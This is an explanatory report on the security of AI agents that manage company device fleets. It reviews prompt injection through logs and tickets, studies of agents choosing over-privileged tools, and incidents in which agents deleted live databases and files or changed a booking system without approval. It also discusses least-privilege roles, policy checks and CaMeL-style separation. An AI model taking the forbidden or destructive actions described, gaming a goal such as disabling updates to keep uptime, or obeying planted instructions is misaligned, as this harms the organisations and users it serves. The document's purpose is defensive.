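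Microsoft's commercial prompt injection filter caught one of Shah's 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both filters detected the same text outside a log.

An agent that can only read is safer, but it can still mislead the people who act on its reports. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested attacks on GPT-4o mini through security logs. As in the earlier study, direct orders to the model did not work. The model was much easier to manipulate when it summarised logs than when it classified them or recommended a response. A technician who reads only the summary could approve the wrong change or overlook an infected laptop.

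Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the agent starts work, the defenders send a harmless marker through every public entry point they can find and note which telemetry fields it appears in. AIOpsShield then replaces any value in those fields with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads it. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused many errors. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

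This defence suits server logs better than fleet management. It works only if defenders find every field that an outsider can fill in, and if the agent doesn't need the contents of those fields. A help-desk agent needs the text of a ticket, because it describes the problem. The filter is also designed for an attacker who can reach only the application's public side, while an intruder who controls a managed laptop may be able to change far more of what it reports. For data that cannot be filtered this way, the operator has to separate the software that reads untrusted text from the software that can act.

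None of these experiments used device-management software, and vendors have since released newer models, so the exact rates may not apply to a current fleet agent. Because results differed between models, an organisation still has reason to test the model and instructions it plans to use, and to retest them when the vendor changes the model.

### Choosing more power than the task needs

An agent can exceed its task even when the request is proper and the data are clean. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an operator tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates because they require reboots. It meets its target but leaves the system open to attack. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

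In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured a more ordinary kind of overreach, in which an agent uses a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. They built 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and computing infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent one task, three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege tools. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege one. The researchers checked this with two other models and human reviewers.

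In one scenario, a user asks the agent to raise the request limit for one service in a test environment. The agent can change that service's settings through the normal process or use an administrator's override that skips the usual checks. Qwen3-4B, a small model, used the override immediately.

The scenarios also imitate unreliable systems. The first call to each lower-privilege tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call succeeds. The higher-privilege tools always work. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one. Each agent had up to five turns.

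Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10% overall. Some of the highest rates were in the infrastructure scenarios, which are closest to fleet management: 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 7.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Most models were more likely to take administrator rights or bypass a safety check than to act on more users or systems than the task required. This is mildly encouraging for fleets, where the number of devices affected matters most, but a tool with administrator rights may reach every device anyway.

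Temporary failures strongly affected GPT-5.2's choice of tool. It chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Such failures are routine in fleet management because laptops are often asleep, offline or waiting for their next check-in. An agent that looks for a stronger command when one goes unanswered would have many opportunities to do so.

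Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, and both became much better at refusing. But the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This is not very surprising, because the requests in these scenarios are harmless and the agent's mistake is in how it carries them out.

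Instructing models to prefer the least powerful tool reduced the problem, but less so once tools began to fail. More specific training worked better. Three small models saw examples of restrained tool use and were then rewarded for finishing tasks without the higher-privilege tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the best of the three models reached 18.9%, with little loss of general ability. The training tasks were new, but they used the same pattern of errors as the test, in which a second attempt always works, so the benefit could be smaller when a fault lasts for hours.

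In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested a simpler remedy. In October 2026 they ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models, adding a label to each tool's description that gave its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced the rate of over-privileged choices, by the earlier measure, from 38.4% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5-397B and from 18.0% to 5.5% for Kimi K2.5. Labels that showed response times in the same format did not significantly lower the rate for any model, so the information about privilege caused the reduction.

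However, much of the improvement came from agents merely delaying their use of higher-privilege tools. The earlier measure doesn't count such use once an agent has tried each lower-privilege tool, even though a second attempt at any of them would succeed. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted every scenario in which an agent used a higher-privilege tool at any point. The table gives their results for the five larger models, as percentages of scenarios. The instruction told the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry at the same privilege level first.

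| Model | Used a higher-privilege tool: no help | With labels | With instruction | With both | Completed the task without one: no help | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 51.3 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
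| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Labels and the instruction together helped all five models, but three of them still used a higher-privilege tool in more than a third of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used one, but it also completed few tasks. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the failure. On a fleet, stopping is often better than using a higher-privilege tool, since a technician can deal with an unpatched laptop the next day. But an operator under pressure to close tickets may try to remove this behaviour.

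Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can supplement enforced limits but not replace them. The labels must come from a source that an attacker cannot alter, since a false label could steer an agent towards a dangerous tool. Narrower roles do not depend on the agent's judgement, because an agent cannot use a right that its account lacks.

### Damage outside the laboratory

Agents have already destroyed live data without any attacker. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 confused a company's live system with its test system. The title quotes the agent's report, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov blames the unrestricted rights the developer had allowed. If the agent's account could have reached only the test system, the same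 confusion would probably have ended in an error message.

Such mistakes are hard to interrupt because agents act quickly. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. A supervisor watching the screen would have had little chance to understand the command and stop it.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an accident closer to device management. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, so a program that deletes everything inside a folder can follow the link and erase files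 elsewhere. Clean-up scripts for company laptops carry the same risk, and a test on a laptop without junctions would not reveal it.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected its guidance to a case that ABC News reported. A user wanted a place in a gym class, and an AI assistant changed the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had not explicitly approved either step.

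Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such failures. The count also cannot show how often agents fail, because it omits tasks they completed safely.

A news search found no public case, as of early December 2026, of an AI agent damaging a managed device fleet. This is weak evidence that fleets are safe, because many of the agents now on sale for this work only recommend or prepare changes, and a company whose agent disabled a few hundred laptops might not announce it.

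## How narrowly can the agent's rights be drawn?

Security agencies and software vendors disagree about whether an agent should hold rights over a fleet at all. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Vendors reply that IT teams can no longer patch quickly enough by hand. Microsoft (2026), presenting new AI features for Intune, counted roughly 40,000 newly published software vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, about 220 a day. It also noted that attackers can turn a new vulnerability into a working attack in under a day. Microsoft sells the automation it recommends, and any one company runs only a small part of the affected software. But the company still has to patch that part quickly. Huntress saw the first burst of attacks on Bomgar six days after its maker released a fix.

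The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because in Microsoft's description IT staff still review the agent's plans and approve changes. "Patching" can also involve very different rights. An agent that can install one approved update on a small test group is far less dangerous than one that patches by running any script on every laptop. A task's risk therefore depends largely on the right the agent uses to do it.

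A right can be limited to particular identities, actions, devices, arguments and periods of time. An argument is a value that accompanies a command, such as the name of an update or the deadline for a restart. A rule that an agent "may restart laptops" limits only the action and leaves the other four as broad as the system permits.

### Whose account the agent uses

Besides delegated access and an application identity, Microsoft offers a third option, which is to give the agent its own user identity. The agent then has an account in the company directory, much as an employee does, and administrators assign roles to that account. Microsoft describes this kind of access as persistent and accumulative, whereas delegated access lasts only for the request.

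Intune's Vulnerability Remediation Agent has gone from using an administrator's identity to having its own in about a year. In July 2025, according to Microsoft, the agent ran persistently as the administrator who had set it up. A read-only role was enough for the setup, but if someone with broader permissions did it, the agent ran with those permissions. Administrators had to remove and reinstall the agent to change its identity. Only the person who had set up the agent could see its session details, so colleagues could not easily check its work.

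Devicebase's *Update for the Vulnerability Remediation Agent for Security Copilot in Intune* (2025) reports that from September 2025 administrators could choose another account for the agent. A company could then create an account with few rights for the agent to use. It could also use device groups in Defender, Microsoft's security product, to limit which machines the agent could examine.

By May 2026 the agent created its own identity and user account in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts and roles. The new account starts without the rights it needs, and Microsoft disables the agent until an administrator grants them. The agent needs only to read applications and device configurations in Intune and security data in Defender. Customers with older installations had 90 days from the release of the new identity to switch, and they cannot switch back. The change did not reach every agent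 at once, and in early 2026 the Change Review Agent still ran under an Intune administrator's account.

Microsoft says it created a separate type of identity for agents because autonomous software is unpredictable. An agent with its own account also does not gain permissions when the person who installed it is promoted, or stop working when that person leaves, and security staff can disable it without locking out a colleague. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, reports that Microsoft is extending these identities to agents that its security sensors discover on company computers.

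A separate account does not solve the confused deputy problem, because an employee's request still runs with the agent's rights. The account also has to be managed, and in its general advice on least privilege for agents, Microsoft recommends a named human owner, a written purpose and a shutdown procedure that invalidates the agent's credentials. Microsoft also warns against sharing one secret among several agents, because staff then cannot tell which agent acted or revoke only one agent's access.

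The rights can also grow after a company has approved the agent. In November 2026, Microsoft announced a limited preview in which the Vulnerability Remediation Agent, which had previously only given advice, builds and executes patching plans (Microsoft, 2026). A read-only account cannot install anything, so either the agent's account needs more rights or another component must do the installing. According to Microsoft, such changes usually go wrong when a team gives an agent a broad reading role, later wants it to fix what it finds, and grants more rights than the fix requires because nobody redesigns the role.

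### Actions and devices

Intune uses role-based access control, in which an administrator builds a role from separate permissions and assigns it to an account. The permissions can be specific enough to let an account restart devices but not wipe them. The assignment also names the groups of users and devices on which the holder may act. Scope tags, which are labels on devices, policies and applications, determine which of these the holder can see. An agent with its own user account can have such a role.

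An agent that uses an application identity gets its rights from Microsoft Graph, where each permission covers more actions. One permission, whose name ends in "PrivilegedOperations.All", covers restarting a device, locking it, resetting its passcode and wiping it. An agent that needs to restart laptops after an update would therefore also be able to wipe any laptop in the fleet. Palo Alto Networks' Intune connector requires this permission.

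Until 2025, the Microsoft Graph permission to change device settings also allowed a program to upload scripts. Microsoft then created separate permissions for reading and writing scripts. A reviewer who approved a settings tool before the change may have unknowingly given it the power to run code on every laptop.

If an agent may manage only the devices in a certain group, its limits depend on who can change the group's membership. Entra can fill a group automatically from details such as a device's name, which the device's user can often change. An agent that can edit groups can add to the devices it manages. The group that limits an agent should therefore rely on information that only administrators can set, and the agent should have no right to edit that group.

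Products do not always apply these limits consistently. In its May 2026 documentation, Microsoft states both that the scope tag on the Vulnerability Remediation Agent's account limits the agent's behaviour and that the preview does not support scope tags. Administrators may also be able to see the agent's findings about devices their roles do not cover. An organisation that uses scope tags to keep subsidiaries apart would need to test whether they restrict the agent before relying on them.

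### The script problem

An agent that can run any script as SYSTEM can bypass finer limits on its rights on that device. An administrator may deny the agent the wipe command, but a script can delete the same files. It can also remove the security software, create a new administrator account or read the documents of everyone who uses the machine. Time limits fail as well, because an agent that holds the right for ten minutes can schedule a task for next month. Restricting which devices the agent can target is the most effective of these limits, since Intune still delivers the script only to permitted groups, but a script can use passwords it finds on one laptop to sign in to others.

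Some permissions effectively include the right to run scripts. An administrator who uploads a Windows application to Intune also supplies the command that installs it, and the endpoint client can run that command as SYSTEM. An agent that may upload packages can therefore run any command. The right to assign a package that staff have already uploaded and tested is much narrower.

Searching scripts for dangerous commands is a weak safeguard. PowerShell offers many ways to write the same instruction, and a script can download the rest of its code after the check.

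A runbook limits the agent to a procedure that staff have written. The agent selects the runbook and supplies a few typed parameters, such as a device from its permitted group, an item from a fixed list or a whole number between two limits. For example, if laptops often need a service restarted, staff can write a runbook that accepts a device and one of three names, instead of the arbitrary text that a general script tool accepts. The names might be the update service, the print service and the company's VPN client. Staff can test all three on each version of Windows they support, which they cannot do for every script a model might write.

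If a parameter accepts free text and the runbook pastes that text into a PowerShell command, an attacker can hide a second command in it. The runbook should reject any value that is not on its list of allowed values. A fixed procedure can still contain errors. For example, a reviewer would need to check whether a runbook that clears temporary folders follows Windows junctions, the error that led an agent to delete 48,000 files.

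Atera's Robin similarly runs only scripts that the IT team has marked for AI use. Microsoft recommends giving agents a fixed set of approved tools, and warns against relying on a prompt or a belief that "the agent will only do X". Some component still needs the right to run the script, but it can be ordinary code that accepts only the listed requests. The agent must not be able to edit or add runbooks, or it would regain the right to run free-form scripts.

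### For one task, or for one call

A role fixes an agent's rights until someone edits it. Research on authorisation aims to grant rights in smaller units. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and argue that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call as the agent makes it. This applies complete mediation, an older security principle that every access should be checked. The check has to consider whose authority the agent is using, for which task, and through whom that authority passed. Each time one agent hands work to another, the rights it passes on should be narrower.

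For example, a role might allow the agent to patch the laptops in a test group. A right for one task would let it install this month's browser update on those laptops until the evening, and a decision on one call would let it install that update on one laptop now. A system that also considers the session's history might refuse even this call if the agent had just read a message from an outsider.

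Each finer level of permission needs more information. To limit an agent to its task, a system must work out what the task requires, and it can underestimate or overestimate this. *PAuth*, a Microsoft research project on task-level permissions, criticises OAuth, the common standard for letting a program into a user's account, for granting permissions too broad for a single task.

Checking each call separately also fails to limit the combined effect of many permitted calls, a problem that Surapani and colleagues consider largely unsolved. An agent with permission to restart one laptop at a time can restart 80,000 in turn unless a separate cap limits the number or rate of restarts.

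### Rights that expire

Just-in-time elevation limits how long the agent holds powerful rights. The agent normally has a minimal role, gains a stronger one when a job needs it and automatically loses the stronger role afterwards. Microsoft advises companies to keep the agent's identity stable and put the time limit on its roles, tokens or approvals, because creating a new identity for every task would make the agents hard to manage. Microsoft also warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

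Microsoft's tool for this is Privileged Identity Management, which administrators have long used for their own accounts. It lets a person who is eligible for a role activate it for a set period. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) extended the tool, in preview, to AI agents and to application roles, which a program defines for its own functions. Microsoft's (2026) list of new features from 3 December also includes the preview of temporary application roles. A company could define such a role in the program that runs its runbooks and give it to the agent for an hour at a time.

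At the speed reported at Stryker, an attacker could wipe about 27,000 devices before a one-hour role expires. Expiry mainly helps while the agent is idle, because a credential stolen then carries no strong rights. Even this benefit disappears if the agent can activate the role without anyone's approval, because the thief can too.

Expiry also doesn't cancel commands that are still waiting for a laptop to check in. If one was a mistake, someone has to cancel it on the management server as well as withdraw the role.

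Microsoft announced a more ambitious approach, called dynamic permissions, on 19 October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) summarises the plan as granting access for each task and tightening it as an agent's risk rises. An agent is meant to start with no authority or the minimum, then receive rights for an approved task for as long as the task lasts. Company-wide rules can stop it from gaining authority that its user lacks.

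The first preview did much less than the announced design, which grants rights task by task. Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, examined it in a test environment on 17 November. Administrators could list resources and switch on a function that finds and corrects excessive permissions among the rights an identity already has. Many resource types were unsupported, and some applications showed only "Unable to check". This was one person's look at a new feature, and its coverage may improve quickly.

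The preview already lets administrators import rules that name pairs of roles no identity may hold together. Bradley gives the example of creating an invoice and approving its payment. A fleet operator might use such a rule to bar an agent that deploys changes from also approving them, if the preview supports the roles involved.

### Extra rights at a price

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes another approach, in which an agent has a small baseline of rights and draws on a budget to borrow more. It can borrow only within an envelope set by its owner, and a ceiling forbids some rights and combinations of rights however much budget remains. Each loan expires. A program outside the model issues the credentials and deducts each loan's charge from the budget, which slowly refills.

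The cost per minute depends on the kind of right and on the agent's situation. In the paper's example, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3 and permission to administer 9. The program adds up the weights of the borrowed rights and multiplies the total by

s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. The main forbidden combination has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a means of changing things or sending data out. With one part present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The program refuses the third outright. Repeated requests raise the price further, which discourages an agent from asking again and again.

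The agent can see how much of its budget each right uses, and can use less by returning a right early. But once it reads sensitive data, that access counts against the budget for the rest of the session, even if the agent gives up the right to read it, because the data may still be in its memory.

The paper illustrates this with a coding agent that repairs a failed software build. The agent borrows permission to read the code for six minutes, then adds permission to write for another six, which costs 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240. In a second scenario, planted instructions tell the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out, and the ceiling blocks both attempts to publish. These figures come from a short simulation with illustrative parameters, and the paper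 leaves open whether real agents would respond to the prices.

The main guarantee does not depend on their response. An agent that starts with the example's full budget of 600 units and regains 5 a minute can use at most 900 units in an hour unless its owner allows more. That is enough to hold at most five write permissions for the whole hour, even when each uses units at the lowest rate. The guarantee fails if the agent can reach a credential that the issuing program does not control, such as one stored inside a tool.

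This design would fit fleet management poorly. A help-desk agent reads an employee's ticket, examines the employee's laptop and repairs it. If the company classes the laptop's data as sensitive, this ordinary job combines all three forbidden parts, and the agent would need the owner's approval or a second session that receives only checked information. The weights also reflect the kind of operation, not the number of machines. Permission to write to a group of 80,000 devices could carry the same weight as permission to write to a group of five, unless the owner assigned a weight to each device separately.

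Parkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that the budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but not the harm it can do. They advise forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each use. A wipe command belongs in that category, since an agent needs only a moment of authority to send it.

### A role for a patching agent

In a hypothetical company with 80,000 computers, about as many as Stryker reportedly lost, staff approve updates and maintain a pilot group of 800 machines. The table shows one possible role for an agent that patches this fleet.

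| Level | Right | Devices | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Installed software, missing updates and installation results | All 80,000 | No documents, disk recovery keys or local administrator passwords |
| Start | Install an update | Pilot group of 800 | Only updates on the approved list; at least 24 hours' notice of a restart; right expires after one hour |
| Start | Run a runbook that restarts the update service, clears its cache or collects its log | One pilot device per call | No free text; right expires after 20 minutes |
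| Start | Pause a rollout | All 80,000 | Only a person can resume it; the technician on duty receives an alert |
| Propose only | Extend an update beyond the pilot group | The other 79,200 | Must name the update, groups, deadline and pilot results |
| Propose only | Install an update urgently or remove one | All 80,000 | Must give the reason and the evidence |
| Propose only | Add an update to the approved list or write a new runbook | None until staff publish it | Staff test it first |
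| Never | Wipe, retire or lock a device, or reset a passcode | None | No exceptions |
| Never | Run a free-form script or upload an application | None | No exceptions |
| Never | Change groups, roles, scope tags, approval rules or credentials | None | No exceptions |
| Never | Disable security software or delete logs | None | No exceptions |

"Never" means the agent's account lacks the right and no approval can add it, so a person who needs to wipe a lost laptop does so from their own account. Microsoft's Device Offboarding Agent, as Devicebase describes it, is a precedent for "propose only."

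On an ordinary patch day, the agent reads the inventory, activates the one-hour right and assigns the new update to the pilot group. Suppose that by the next day 770 machines have installed it, 18 are offline and 12 report errors. The agent runs a repair runbook on each of the 12, refers any that still fail to a technician and proposes the next group, all without needing a script of its own.

If someone stole this agent's credential, they could install updates that staff had already approved, run three minor repairs and pause rollouts. Pausing leaves machines open to attack, so each pause triggers an alert. The most valuable thing they could still steal is the inventory, which shows which updates each computer lacks. The company could reduce that risk by giving the agent only totals for machines outside the pilot group.

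The role would also have stopped the insider in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, who asked a patching agent to clean up firewall logs. The role would do less against a planted diagnosis that recommends downgrading software to a vulnerable version. The agent could not make that change itself, but it could propose it convincingly to a person.

Intune alone cannot enforce the whole table. Its roles can give the agent's account read access and leave out the forbidden actions, but they don't check that an update is on the company's list or that a restart comes with 24 hours' notice. A separate program would check both conditions and hold the right to deploy updates. That program should not have the Graph permission for privileged operations, or a flaw in it could expose the wipe command. It doesn't need remote restarts, because Windows can restart itself after an update according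 to its own settings.

### What narrow rights cost

Narrow rights sometimes block work that should go ahead. A laptop added to the fleet yesterday may not be in any group yet, so the agent can't patch it. The 24 hours' notice before a restart suits a routine update, but attackers may have a working exploit sooner. A company can prepare for this with an emergency role that has a shorter notice period and that only a person can activate.

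Each refusal can also lead to a request for more access, which moves work back to staff. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure that one vendor's users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission prompts. If administrators do the same, a narrow role with frequent exceptions may protect a fleet little better than a broad one. The role should therefore cover routine work, as the patching agent's role does on most days.

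Staff also have to spend time maintaining the approved list, checking the rules that fill the groups and testing each runbook when Windows changes. Vendors change the rights too, as Microsoft did when it separated script permissions and gave customers 90 days to move to agent identities.

Organisations often neglect this work. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that identities in the cloud systems it analysed used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more rights than they needed. They propose automating part of the review. The system would suggest adding a right to an agent's baseline if the agent had borrowed it in most of its recent tasks, and removing rights the agent had stopped using. The owner would still decide, because frequent use of a right does not make it safe to hold permanently.

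Unforeseen tasks are the hardest to accommodate. If an update breaks the company's VPN client in a new way, no runbook will cover the repair. The agent can still read the results, suggest a cause and draft a procedure for a technician to test on one machine and publish. The first repair may take hours, but later repairs take minutes because they reuse the published procedure.

During an outage, staff will be tempted to give the agent a general script right to save that time. Microsoft says the fastest way to create long-term risk is to grant broad administrator roles to get a pilot project moving and never withdraw them. The company doesn't have to take that risk to repair the VPN, because a technician who already holds script rights can check the agent's draft script and run it.

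## How can reading, deciding and executing be separated?

In the patching role above, a separate program, rather than the agent, checks each update request and holds the right to deploy it. Security engineers call this privilege separation. A large part of the software handles untrusted input without special rights, and a small part holds those rights and accepts only a short list of requests.

### The OpenSSH design

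OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, is a classic example. Its server has to read messages from people before verifying who they are. It also needs the highest rights on the machine, for instance to start a session for whoever logs in. When one process did both jobs, an error in the code that read messages could give a stranger complete control of the machine.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the work of each connection between two processes. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. Until the user logs in, it runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty directory. A privileged process, the monitor, waits for its requests. The monitor has a table of requests that are valid before login, some of which can be made only once, and it shuts down if it receives any other request. After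 login, the monitor switches to a different table, and the unprivileged process gets the user's own rights.

The monitor keeps the server's private key. When the unprivileged process needs a signature made with that key, it sends a request to the monitor and receives only the signature. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can misuse these requests but cannot steal the key.

Provos and colleagues found that the design limited the damage from flaws that had led to full takeovers of earlier versions, including some unknown when they built it. The flaws remained, but in code that had no special privileges. Reviewers could also concentrate on the much smaller privileged part.

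Attackers can then target the messages between the processes, and OpenSSH's developers are still strengthening that boundary 23 years later. In April 2025, OpenSSH's *release 10.0* moved the login code into its own program with separate memory. According to heise's *OpenSSH 10 relies on standards for quantum-safe key exchange*, this should limit the effects of attacks such as those using the regreSSHion flaw of 2024. Version 10.4 added stricter checks on data that the processes pass to each other, according to Openwall (2026).

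### The same division on a fleet

The work of an agent that manages devices can be divided among four parts. A reader, a language model without tools, reads the tickets, logs and script output. A planner, also a model, chooses the next action but has no credentials. A policy check allows or refuses that action. An executor, a small program without AI, sends allowed actions to the management server and is the only part that holds the server's credential.

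Suppose an employee files a ticket saying that a laptop no longer installs updates. The reader extracts the device and the type of problem, and the planner picks a runbook that restarts the update service. The policy check confirms that the agent may run the runbook on that laptop, and the executor runs it. Instructions hidden in the ticket may alter the reader's output, but the reader can't run anything.

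OpenSSH's monitor is easier to specify than this policy check because the login procedure determines which requests should come next, so a programmer can list them in advance. An employee's request in ordinary language doesn't set a fixed order for the agent's actions. The system therefore needs another way to decide which actions belong to the task, and it also has to control what information the reader can pass to the planner.

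### A policy check, step by step

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy check that sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. Here is a short policy for the patching agent, in a simplified form of Progent's notation:

```
forbid install_update when { update in WITHDRAWN }
allow  install_update when { update in APPROVED
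                             and group == "pilot"
                             and restart_notice_hours >= 24 }
allow  run_runbook    when { name in REPAIRS
                             and device in PILOT_DEVICES }
allow  pause_rollout  when { rollout in ACTIVE_ROLLOUTS }
```

Staff maintain the lists named in capital letters, and the agent cannot edit them. For each request, the check selects the rules for the requested tool and tries the "forbid" rules first. If none applies, it tries the "allow" rules. It refuses any request that matches no rule.

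On patch day, the agent asks to install browser update 142.1 on the pilot group with 24 hours' notice of a restart. The update is not on the withdrawn list, so the "forbid" rule does not apply. It is on the approved list, and the group and notice period also meet the conditions. The check passes the request to the executor, which adds the credential and sends the command.

Later the agent reads a log in which an attacker has planted a false diagnosis. The diagnosis attributes a fault to the current VPN client and recommends version 4.8, which has a known security hole. The agent asks to install version 4.8 on all laptops with no notice. The "forbid" rule blocks the request because staff have withdrawn that version. If they had forgotten to withdraw it, the check would still block the request, because the "allow" rules cover only the pilot group. The check does not use the diagnosis as input,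 so a more convincing one would not change the result.

By default, Progent tells the agent why it refused a call, so the agent can try something else. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) built a check that returns only a generic failure, because an explanation could reveal the policy. The check also holds the credential and filters the answers. On a fleet, such a filter could remove disk recovery keys from an inventory before the agent reads it.

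Progent can also write narrower rules for each task. A language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent has read any outside data, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy refused. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Any other change needs approval. If planted text persuades the drafting model to add the VPN downgrade, the solver detects the new permission and holds the change. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, only 6% of changes needed approval.

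An organisation can place fixed rules above the rules drafted for each task. In Progent, a task's rules can't narrow a fixed "allow" rule, so an organisation should use fixed rules mainly for prohibitions and harmless reads. Millstone and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the data's owner set maximum permissions that each agent's policy can only reduce.

### Fixing the plan before reading

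A policy check acts after hostile text has already influenced the planner. CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps that text away from the planner. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain its steps:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a Python program that sets out the whole task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
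3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model with no tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from, and can refuse a tool call that would use it improperly.

If an administrator asks to install the browser update on every pilot machine that lacks it, the program reads the inventory, compares version numbers and calls the installer where needed. An instruction planted in a laptop's name cannot add a step that wipes the laptop. But untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs, so a false version number could make the program skip a vulnerable machine.

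CaMeL suits this job better than open-ended troubleshooting, in which a technician often decides what to check next after reading a log. Under CaMeL, the privileged model has to write the code that handles the log before anyone has seen it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions before the agents worked reasonably well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also argues that Python, even in CaMeL's restricted version, makes a plan hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language with bounded loops. On a fleet, bounded loops would let a reviewer see the maximum number of devices a plan might touch.

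The protection can fail when agents give work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. The messaging agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A help-desk agent that forwards a ticket to a patching agent could cause the same failure.

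Multi-CaMeL gives each request separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects an instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the data.

### Passing on only restricted types

Some planners need information from untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) restricts what the reader can send the planner to numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, and limits how many values it can send. An attacker can still influence these values but cannot use them to send the planner a sentence.

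For the help desk, the reader might return device 4127, the category "update fails" and the value "true" for "started after a restart". The planner can choose a repair from these values without seeing the employee's words. The design works less well when the important detail is an error message that fits no category.

Jacob and colleagues found a partial answer while building an agent that repairs software. A reader model converts a bug report into a bug category, file numbers and line numbers. A planner that has never seen the report uses these to write three repair plans in ordinary language. Another model, which has read the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. A fleet operator could use the same method to choose among draft diagnoses.

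Restricted types and a fixed plan do not ensure that data are true. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against undefended agents and 25.0% against CaMeL without extra policies. Adding policies that tracked data flow reduced the CaMeL rate only to 23.1%. A false diagnosis in a log is a similar attack, so the policy check still has to limit what the agent can do in response.

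### What the tests measured

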